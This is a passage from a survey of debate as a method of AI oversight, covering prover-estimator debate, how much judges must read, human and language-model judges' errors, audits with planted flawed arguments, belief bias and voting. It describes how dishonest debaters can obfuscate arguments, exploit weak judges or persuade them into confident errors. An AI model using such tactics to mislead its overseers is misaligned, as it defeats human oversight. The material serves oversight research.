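*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursion but changes who has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too low or too high, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. The prover earns a reward if the estimator's later probabilities, or the human judgement at the end, show that it was right about the direction.

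Suppose the prover splits the possible factors of the huge number into four ranges, each equally likely to contain a factor, and claims for each range that it contains none. The estimator can determine that exactly one of these claims is false, but not which one, so it gives each a 75% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with its conclusion that the number is not prime.

If a human could check the chosen range immediately, the prover might pick one at random and say that 75% is too low. It would be right three times out of four and gain 0.25, and otherwise it would lose 0.75, so on average it would gain nothing. The honest estimator does not have to find the error, because the prover cannot gain from an error that it cannot find either.

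This protection can also make an honest prover lose, because an estimator can cast a little doubt on every sub-claim of a sound argument. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires the argument to be stable. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. But if a conclusion depends on all *q* of its sub-claims, then ρ = *q*, because in the worst case the doubts about them add up. Long mathematical proofs are usually of this kind, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to proof-checking software.

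The procedure rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. An honest estimator can still defeat false arguments, with effort comparable to the prover's as long as each split has few sub-claims. In the proof, each additional sub-claim makes the estimator's task more than eight times as large. The guarantees concern average rewards in training, so individual verdicts can be wrong.

The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. Barnes, commenting on the original announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

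### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of the record a judge needs to inspect. Suppose that finding the answer takes a computation with *s* elementary steps, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other names a step that is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then its result and its two inputs:

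bits to read = log₂ s + 3.

For a computation with about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits. If the answer depends on every bit of an input of length *n*, the judge in any debate procedure must read at least about log₂ *n* bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the length of the input for every problem that debates of polynomial length can settle.

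This is encouraging about how much human time debate requires, but it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. The debaters in this model have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always finds the faulty step. The paper leaves open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters had ordinary limits on their computing power.

### When the person gets the last question wrong

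Each procedure leaves a small question for a human to answer. The theories differ in what that question is and in how much they allow for mistakes.

| Procedure | What the person does | What the theory assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Judges one disputed step, along with other raters if opinions vary | Answers can vary, but their average is the standard of correctness |
| Prover-estimator debate | Answers one question at the end of the last round | The answer is correct |
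| Debate query complexity | Checks that one result follows from two inputs | The person makes no mistakes |
| Review by Zhang and colleagues | Carries out a series of small checks | Each check goes wrong with at most a known probability |

In the first three procedures, the verdict can depend entirely on the answer to one question. If people get that kind of question wrong 30% of the time, the verdict will be wrong about as often, however well the debaters narrowed the dispute. People can easily check a step that combines two bits, but they may find it harder to check an inference in ordinary language. In the first experiment by Stephens and colleagues, participants classified only about 65% of syllogisms correctly.

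*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* likewise models human judgement as a source that returns a fixed answer to each question. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops procedures for a single AI system with no opponent, but it also relies on an outside source of answers. Irving has warned that systematic human bias could undermine such schemes regardless of the debate rules, because the lengthy human reasoning that a debate is supposed to stand in for could itself be unsafe.

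Zhang and colleagues allow for a reviewer who makes mistakes when carrying out checks. The reviewer questions one AI system, without an opponent. In their main example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has conflicts, such as a speaker booked for two sessions at once. The organiser checks randomly chosen requirements one at a time, rejecting the schedule if it fails one and accepting it after enough passes.

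Suppose there are 100 requirements, the schedule violates one, and the organiser carries out each check correctly at least 90% of the time. The chance that the bad schedule passes a check is then at most

1 − 0.9 × 1/100 = 0.991.

The organiser needs 332 passes in a row to reduce the risk of accepting the bad schedule to 5%. A good schedule must pass the same checks, and a single mistake by the organiser could get it rejected. Even if the AI always supplies the right records, the guaranteed chance that a good schedule passes is 0.9³³², or practically zero. If each check were 99.9% reliable, the organiser would need 299 passes, and the guaranteed chance that a good schedule passes would still be only about 74%.

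A capable opponent can point to the conflict, so the judge needs one check instead of these hundreds of random ones. An obfuscated argument removes this advantage. If one of 1,024 statements is false, a judge who is 90% reliable would need about 3,400 passed random checks to reach the same 5% risk.

Splitting a task also has to make each part much easier. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). A person who does the whole multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time might accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, which exceeds a 5% target. Five quick random tests, each able to catch a wrong product at least half the time, lower that limit to 3.3%, but only if the person carries out each test correctly about 99% of the time. The full multiplication also met the target when the researchers halved the mental effort they had assumed it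 takes. They chose these values for illustration and did not test any people.

In experiments by Saunders and others (2020), each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' answers made it possible to flag some invalid arguments, but judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

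## Testing, training and combining judges

When judgements of single steps vary that widely, an organiser needs to know how good particular judges are before relying on them. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argued for finding this out, because whether debate works depends partly on facts about people. Researchers could start collecting those facts in 2019, before AI systems argued well, by having people play the debaters.

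Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges". Their model was Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found that some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years and did even better in teams.

Debate is meant for questions that nobody can answer by other means, so nobody can check whether the judge's verdicts on them are right. Irving and Askell therefore proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not. The wrong answer has to be plausible, there must be some facts the judge can check, and a full proof must be too long for either debater to present.

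Judges also must not be able to spot the liar from the debaters' manner. In an informal game, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. People find it hard to lie fluently at that speed, though an AI system might not.

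Judges can also fail for reasons unrelated to the arguments. In a trial debate about theoretical computer science, the judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. A test should therefore check that judges understand the question.

### An audit with planted errors

Irving and Askell's test asks whether the honest debater wins. To learn why a judge goes wrong, an organiser can plant arguments with known defects:

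1. Choose questions with known answers from the field the judges will work in, and supply the same kind of evidence as in real debates.
2. Write arguments that combine true and false premises with valid and invalid steps.
3. For each argument, ask the judge "Does it follow?", "Are the premises true?" and "Which answer is right?", with a confidence rating for each reply.
4. Score the three replies separately.
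5. Repeat the audit later with new arguments.

The story about Mara can supply all four combinations. The judge sees one quotation in which Mara first hears of the sale on Wednesday and another in which she speaks to her brother on Tuesday.

| Planted argument | Does it follow? | Are the premises true? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who first heard of the sale on Wednesday told the truth on Tuesday; Mara first heard on Wednesday; so Mara told the truth. | Yes | Yes |
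| Anyone who knew of the sale before Tuesday lied; Mara knew before Tuesday; so Mara lied. | Yes | No |
| Everyone who lied spoke to the brother on Tuesday; Mara spoke to him on Tuesday; so Mara lied. | No | Yes |
| Everyone who lied knew of the sale before Tuesday; Mara knew before Tuesday; so Mara lied. | No | No |

The right answer is that Mara did not lie, whichever argument the judge reads. Only the sound argument reaches that answer, because a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion. A fair test of how validity affects verdicts therefore compares valid and invalid arguments that both have a false premise and share a conclusion, as in the second and fourth rows.

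Tests should use topics that judges care about as much as the ones in real debates. Trippas and colleagues point out that most syllogism experiments use beliefs nobody particularly cares about, such as whether roses are flowers. A judge who handles such syllogisms well may do worse on a question about their own profession or politics.

Asking judges three questions may itself improve their performance, as rating tasks did for Shaw's readers. To test this, the organiser can ask half of the judges only for a verdict, as in an ordinary debate, and compare the two groups' verdicts. If the judges who answer all three questions do better, real debates should include all three.

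For everyday arguments, judges need to be asked "How much would these premises support the conclusion?" instead of "Does it follow?" The organiser can't work out the right answer by logic alone, so several experts need to agree on one beforehand.

### A hypothetical judge

Suppose a judge assesses 40 steps, half of them valid, and accepts 18 of the 20 valid ones and 8 of the 20 invalid ones. The hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 40%, so sensitivity is

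d′ = z(90%) − z(40%) = 1.28 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.5.

The judge assesses 30 of the 40 steps correctly. In eight of the ten mistakes, the judge accepts an invalid step, which shows a bias towards answering "it follows". Moving the threshold to midway between the two curves would correct this bias, but would only raise accuracy from 75% to about 78% if d′ stayed the same.

The judge then reads 40 more arguments, again half valid and half invalid, each with a premise that a quotation contradicts. The judge marks all 40 of these premises as false but, when asked which answer is right, still accepts the conclusions of 12 of the 20 valid arguments and 5 of the 20 invalid ones.

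Once the judge knows that a needed premise is false, a valid argument supports its conclusion no more than an invalid one does. If the organiser has matched the conclusions, the judge should accept about as many in each group. The gap of 35 percentage points (60% − 25%) measures how much more often this judge accepts a conclusion because it follows from a premise they know is false. The 5 acceptances in the invalid group must have another cause, such as a prior belief or a guess, so some of the 12 in the valid group probably do too.

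Forty arguments give only a rough estimate for one person. The 95% interval for d′ runs from about 0.6 to 2.5, and the interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 64 points. With 160 arguments and the same percentages, the interval for d′ would narrow to about 1.1 to 2.0. A perfect score needs an adjustment because *z*(100%) is infinite. A common remedy is to add half an acceptance and one argument to each group, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

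The right remedy depends on which of the three scores is poor. A judge who misses false premises needs better evidence, and one who accepts invalid steps needs training or simpler steps. This hypothetical judge recognises every false premise but does not use that knowledge when reaching a verdict, so the organiser could have the judge strike out each argument with a false premise before choosing an answer.

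### When errors are rare

Half of the steps in this audit are invalid, but in real work the share may be much smaller. If the same judge checked 1,000 steps, 50 of them invalid, they would catch 30 of the invalid steps and wrongly reject 95 of the 950 valid ones, so about three-quarters of their objections would be mistaken.

Judges might also become less alert. AISI notes that people who audit AI systems may see work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to keep paying attention. Voudouris and colleagues also list limited attention as a bottleneck. An organiser can measure judges' alertness by planting a few errors in ordinary work without telling the judges where they are.

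A judge's good test results may not last if the verdicts are used to train the debaters. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. In their experiments with a model as judge, limiting messages to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. An audit during training should include arguments from recent debates, because the debaters may have found weaknesses that the original test missed.

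### FindTheFlaws, a collection of known errors

Writing good planted errors takes expertise. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long answers in which experts have confirmed the reasoning or identified its flaws.

| Dataset | Subjects | Size | What is known about the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, physics, electrical engineering, computer science, finance | 95 questions | The step containing a planted error, with an explanation |
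| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 319 questions, 222 of them rated reliable | Clinicians' criticisms of GPT-4's answers |
| CELS | Contract law, evidence law, surgery, Lojban | 452 arguments on 113 questions | Expert assessments of every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry, physics | 191 questions | The first wrong step in a solution meant to fool non-experts |
| Python650 | Programming | 648 problems | Which programs have a bug, and what is wrong with arguments about them |

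CELS is the closest to debate because language models wrote arguments for both answers to each question. Its Lojban questions ask which of two sentences in that artificial language is grammatical. At least two experts read each sentence of the arguments and noted whether it was illogical, untrue, or true but misleading. The dataset labels all these faults "flawed", so an organiser who wants to separate false premises from bad inferences would have to sort them using the experts' explanations.

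Experts do not always agree on what counts as a flaw. In CELS, 890 of the 4,843 sentences are labelled "ambiguous" because only one reviewer objected. Recchia and colleagues left these out when they tested AI models. An organiser should do the same or accept that even an excellent judge will appear to make mistakes.

The researchers scored two abilities: deciding whether something was flawed, and identifying the same error as the reference expert. Human experts were much better at the first in several fields:

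| Human experts assessing | Correctly judged sound or flawed | Identified the same error in flawed items |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 58% | 34% |
| Arguments about programs | 92% | 60% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 90% | 59% |
| Sentences in surgical arguments | 91% | 85% |

The clinician assessing the medical answers accepted 92% of the correct ones but also 56% of the flawed ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.3, slightly below the hypothetical judge's, and an even stronger bias towards acceptance. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers mostly chose ones that GPT-4 got wrong.

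Some of the gap between the columns may come from the scoring, because a language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and an argument can have several real faults. Even so, a judge may reach the right verdict by relying on a flaw that isn't there. Such a judge can't reliably catch the next bad argument, so an audit should ask judges to point to the error.

Errors were hardest to identify in arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Human experts identified the reference error in only 26% of these. People may be less likely to look for a flaw when the conclusion is believable, as some theories of belief bias predict, but the experts' low agreement suggests that the flaws were also harder to define.

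Researchers produced many of these errors by asking language models to make mistakes. Debaters trained to win might make different errors, so the datasets are good for a first audit but cannot replace arguments from actual debates.

### Instructions and lessons

The easiest way to improve judges is to tell them to reason logically, but emphatic instructions did not prevent belief bias in the third cigarette experiment. In *Debiasing by instruction*, Evans, Newstead and colleagues (1994) later found that instructions stressing logical necessity could reduce belief bias but did not reliably remove it. An organiser should include such instructions because they are easy to add, but should not expect them to be enough.

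Short lessons work well on some problems. Boissin, De Neys and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, used the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After a brief explanation, many people solved similar puzzles even when they had to answer quickly, and the benefit was still there two months later. The group had less success with syllogisms, as the title of a 2023 paper suggests: *No easy fix for belief bias during syllogistic reasoning?*

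The difference is plausible because the bat-and-ball puzzle has one trap, and a person who understands it can avoid it every time. Syllogisms can be invalid in many ways, and learning to recognise one does not teach a person to recognise the others.

In *Improving Students' Evaluation of Informal Arguments*, Larson, Britt and Kurby (2009) gave students a tutorial on judging short everyday arguments. The tutorial improved their performance overall, but they learned to assess the link between a reason and a claim only if they also received immediate feedback on their answers. The organiser could give judges such feedback on the planted arguments from an audit, but would need to keep others back for the next test.

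Training is less certain to carry over to new material. Lessons given by Ghasemi and colleagues improved judgements of validity but did not reliably improve judgements of believability. Teaching the law of large numbers removed belief bias from written justifications but not from ratings. In both cases, the training helped less with the kind of judgement a debate verdict requires.

Forecasting is a more hopeful comparison. Irving and Askell report that brief training in probability improved people's forecasts even one or two years later, on questions that did not exist when they were trained. But the forecasters were doing the task they had practised. Irving and Askell leave open whether skill transfers from one subject to another, which they consider essential for trusting debate on questions nobody can check. They note that expertise often fails to transfer, although the ability to assess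 arguments might transfer better.

Choosing good reasoners as judges has similar limits. They usually judge validity better but can be just as biased by their beliefs, and Thompson and Evans found that bias on syllogisms did not predict bias on everyday arguments. An organiser should therefore select judges by testing them on the kind of argument they will hear, including arguments whose conclusions they already believe.

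### When research makes judges more confident in an error

Another way to help judges is to let them look things up. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and his co-workers asked 106 people to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched online for about 20 minutes before giving a final answer. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

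The list did not help. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.19). GPT-4 itself was right on 75% of the questions, so participants could have done as well by always accepting its answer without doing any research.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants on average became more confident in its answer after their research. Their confidence rose less than it did when GPT-4 was right, so the research had some value. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI, but that is good evidence only if they would probably have found a contradiction had one existed. Specialists thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

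The experiment had no opposing debater to supply the contradiction. It does show that an audit needs to compare judges' accuracy with how often they would be right if they always accepted the AI's answer. In practice this baseline may be well above the 50% of most debate experiments, so a procedure that improves on 50% could still be less accurate than accepting every answer.

### Votes, discussion and confidence

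If individual judges are not good enough, several together might be. UK AISI's 2025 research priorities in cognitive science include studying whether to pool people's ratings, weight them by confidence, let people discuss them, or allow more time. More time does not always help, since very easy questions need little of it and very hard ones may not benefit from it. AISI also wanted human trials of cross-examination and prover-estimator debate, and tests of whether small changes in a debate produce large changes in the verdict. AISI says the programme has since funded 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields that include cognitive science.

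Carro and colleagues tested several of these ideas. To study voting, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had already judged the same debate separately.

| Method | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% (31 groups) | 62.5% (45 groups) |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% (33 groups) | 65.3% (47 groups) |

Both improvements are significant (p = .028), but they are measured between votes before and after a debate, so they do not show how much better a vote is than a single judge. The individuals in these groups gained only 13 points, since 19.9% switched to the right answer and 6.9% switched away from it.

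Voting can turn a gain of 13 points into one of 19 by arithmetic alone. If three people vote independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p).

A majority vote is right more often than a single judge when *p* is above one half, and less often when it is below. If each judge were right 45% of the time before a debate and 58% afterwards, the majority would be right about 43% and 62% of the time, close to the actual results. On these figures, a majority vote after the debate is only about 4 percentage points more accurate than a single judge.

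Weighting votes by confidence gave the correct answer in two more of the 72 groups than an ordinary vote did, both before and after the debate. That difference is too small to show that weighting works better.

Discussion did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In another condition, people who had judged a debate joined an online chat of two to four participants, with a neutral coordinator, for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, and it was 62.2% after the discussion. During the discussion, 5.5% of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and 4.7% switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Yet their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale. Among people who instead discussed the question with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was also not a significant change.

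One likely reason is that everybody in a group had read the same debate, so they had few new facts to offer one another. Discussion might help more if each judge had examined different evidence.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which judgements to keep. In the pooled debate data, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and kept 27.6% of the judgements.

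An organiser could accept confident verdicts and send the other questions to experts or a longer debate. But a quarter of the confident verdicts were still wrong, and the other questions may be the difficult ones for which the organiser most needs help. A confidence cut-off that works for one procedure may also fail for another. In the consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly, so judges there may have been confident because the consultant was persuasive.

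### Why a majority can keep an error

A majority vote can correct a mistake made by one judge, but not one that most of the judges share. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which covers both effects.

The experiment by Carro and colleagues illustrates this. In half of the groups, most members began with a false general belief about the technology. The debate helped these groups, which started at 19.4% accuracy, but their confidence-weighted vote afterward was still right in only 16 of 36 cases (44.4%). In the other 36 groups, where most members began with a true belief, the vote after the debate was right in 31 (86.1%).

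Extra judges also add less information when their mistakes tend to coincide. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula that applies to people as well. If each of *K* judges errs with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then the variance of the share who err is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

If the judges are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. With a correlation of 0.3, eleven judges are worth only about 2.8 independent ones, a hundred and one are worth about 3.3, and no panel would be worth more than 3.4. The formula describes only how much the vote varies. If the average judge is wrong more often than right on some type of question, a larger panel will be wrong more consistently.

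Choosing judges who agree with one another, as Khan and colleagues partly did, could make shared errors more likely by favouring people with the same misconception. A panel whose members have different prior beliefs is safer, provided they judge well enough for their disagreement to be informative.

An audit can reveal shared errors if the organiser counts results by argument as well as by judge. Suppose eleven judges each get 70% of the planted arguments right. If they all get the same 30% wrong, a majority vote will be right 70% of the time, instead of the 92% expected if their errors were independent, and adding more judges of the same kind will not improve it. The organiser then has to find out what the misjudged arguments have in common and supply the evidence or training those judges lack.

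## Language models as judges

People cannot supply the millions of verdicts that training may require, so developers often use another language model as the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that human labels are expensive and that developers usually collect them in advance. Those labels therefore describe the outputs of an earlier version of the model in training, whereas a model judge can score each new output as it appears. The difference in scale is already visible in research, where Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

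Training on a model's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues think developers could naturally come to use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case the judge will often be weaker than the model it judges. Replacing human judges with models does not solve the problem of belief bias if the models have the same bias.

### Belief bias in syllogism tests

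Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, asked 14 models whether the conclusions of 160 syllogisms followed from the premises. The set contained 40 basic syllogisms in four versions each: the original, one with the premises in reverse order, one with nonsense words, and one with both changes. They labelled every syllogism for validity and for whether its conclusion was believable. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when the two labels agreed minus its accuracy when they conflicted.

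Twelve of the 14 models did better when the labels agreed, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points (p = 0.028). But much of this gap probably has nothing to do with belief. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so 64 of the 84 invalid syllogisms fell into the group where the labels agreed, along with only 18 of the 76 valid ones. A model that called everything invalid would get 64 of the 82 agreeing syllogisms right (78%) and 20 of the 78 conflicting ones (26%), a gap of 52 points.

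More generally, suppose a model accepts a share *H* of valid syllogisms and rejects a share *R* of invalid ones, whatever the conclusion. Its expected gap is then

0.524 × (R − H).

The table compares this figure with the gap that Poddar and colleagues reported. The rejection rates follow from their published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Reported gap | Gap expected without belief bias |
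|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4.6 | 99–100% | 98–99% | 100% | 1 to 2 | About 1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 96% | 95% | 97% | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96% | 92% | 100% | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 89% | 87% | 91% | 13 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 79% | 89% | 71% | −8 | −9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 73% | 43% | 100% | 28 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 47% | 91% | 32 | 23 |
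| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 93% | 46% | −14 | −25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 51% | 77% | 13 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 16% | 98% | 47 | 43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 42% | 61% | 21 | 10 |

Llama 3.2 3B has the largest reported gap, at 47 points, but 43 of those points arise because it rejected nearly everything. Across all 14 models, subtracting the expected gap leaves an average of about 4 points. This average may understate the effect of belief on ordinary conclusions, because half of the syllogisms use nonsense words, where belief can have no effect.

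The researchers also scored the same answers against the believability labels. The best models scored about 52%, and the researchers concluded from this that these models struggle to judge plausibility. But they had asked the models only about validity. The validity and believability labels agree on 82 of the 160 syllogisms, so a perfect judge of validity would score 51% on this measure.

How much a model reasons before answering can greatly affect its judgments. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 5,000 Japanese syllogisms that were all valid but had unbelievable conclusions. GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7% of them. GPT-5-nano accepted 98.8% at its default reasoning setting, but only 69.2% at the lowest one. Because every syllogism was valid, a model that accepted every argument would have scored 100%. The test therefore shows that GPT-5-nano was less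 likely to accept these arguments when it reasoned less, but not whether it was also worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, searched the internal activity of language models for the cause of belief bias. They tested ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families on 1,280 syllogisms. Half had conclusions that are true in the real world, such as "Some dogs are canines", and half had false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats".

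These are the shares of correct answers that Qwen2.5-32B gave about validity:

| Syllogism | Immediate answer | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 99% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68% | 87% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98% | 100% |

When the model answered immediately, it accepted 32% of invalid arguments with true conclusions but only 2% of those with false ones. The formula for sensitivity, with the usual adjustment for the perfect score, gives a d′ of about 2.9 for true conclusions and 2.2 for false ones. The threshold for calling an argument valid was about 1.5 standard deviations lower when the conclusion was true. The model therefore distinguished valid from invalid arguments much better than most people in the human experiments, but like them it was more likely to call an argument valid when the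 conclusion was believable. All ten models showed some belief bias when they answered immediately, and all but one showed less after reasoning step by step.

To find how a model represents validity, the researchers recorded its internal activity just before it answered. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers. They averaged the lists for arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The result is a vector, or direction, that points from "invalid" towards "valid". They made a plausibility vector the same way, using separate statements that the model had called true or false.

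Bertolazzi and colleagues tested whether each vector affects the model's answers by adding or subtracting it while the model was running. In the later layers, the validity vector could reverse nearly all of the model's validity judgements, and the plausibility vector could do the same for judgements of truth. In some layers, each vector also reversed the other kind of judgement.

The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in the two main models (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A vector separating harmless requests from harmful ones had little in common with the validity vector, which makes it less likely that the two vectors were similar only because both point towards a favourable answer. Models and prompts with more similar vectors showed more belief bias (p = 0.017).

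This similarity does not fully explain belief bias, because step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias without making the vectors significantly less similar. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that models confuse the two properties because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. If they are right, models may have been trained on few valid arguments with a false premise, the kind a dishonest debater is likely to use.

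The researchers also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the model's average activity during the plausibility task from its average during the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it at one layer while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the belief effect fell from 35 points to 7, so errors depended less on whether the conclusion was plausible, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The researchers chose the layer that gave the best results, so the intervention may work less well on new material.

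### Judges released in 2026

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. The best of them made almost no errors on simple syllogisms, so we can learn little about stronger models from such tests. A judge may also respond to irrelevant features other than believability. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested for nine such biases in seven language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They had each judge compare two answers to a question, then changed a detail such as the order of the answers.

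The five models from 2026 rarely changed their verdicts when the order of the answers changed. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. These were 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models, but more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. An organiser who chooses a cheaper judge should therefore repeat the audit, even if a larger model has passed it.

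### Accuracy in debates

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 Google DeepMind study, debate helped model judges mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. According to Carro and colleagues, debate otherwise offered little advantage over having the judge answer directly, and could reduce accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

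Carro and colleagues gave model judges the same kind of debates as their human participants, with no hidden text. In one condition, the judges answered normally. In another, the researchers prompted half of them to answer as someone with a true general belief about the technology, and the other half as someone with a false one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | Normal prompt, before and after debate | Instilled beliefs, before and after debate |
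|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

With the normal prompt, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Accuracy fell for all three small open models, most sharply for Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues contrast these results with the clear improvement among people, but people started at 41% accuracy, while the larger models already knew most of the answers. GPT-5.2's error rate fell by 37%, from 15.1% to 9.6%, compared with a 28% fall for people. Relative to how much each could improve, debate therefore helped GPT-5.2 at least as much as it helped people.

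Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. With false beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges may not have been reasoning from a belief as a person would. The prompt told them to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Models may differ in which instruction they follow more closely.

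Giving judges a point of view had a different result in Rahman and colleagues' experiments on claims about COVID-19. They gave GPT-4o judges personas based on the human participants, including their age, education, politics and views on the disease. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they did not, compared with 70.1% for people. Without personas, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time.

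It is unclear why personas helped, but it was probably not by imitating people accurately. The persona judges agreed with the human verdicts in 66.1% of debates. Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree in about 61% even if their errors were unrelated. The personas therefore reproduced few of the mistakes that people made, which makes them a poor way to predict which arguments will mislead human judges.

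### When a critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied tasks in which the judge could see all the information it needed. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second copy of that model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the solution, so neither copy had to defend an answer it had rejected. In the comparison condition, a consultant defended its own solution without a critic.

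The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by always giving the same verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
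| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

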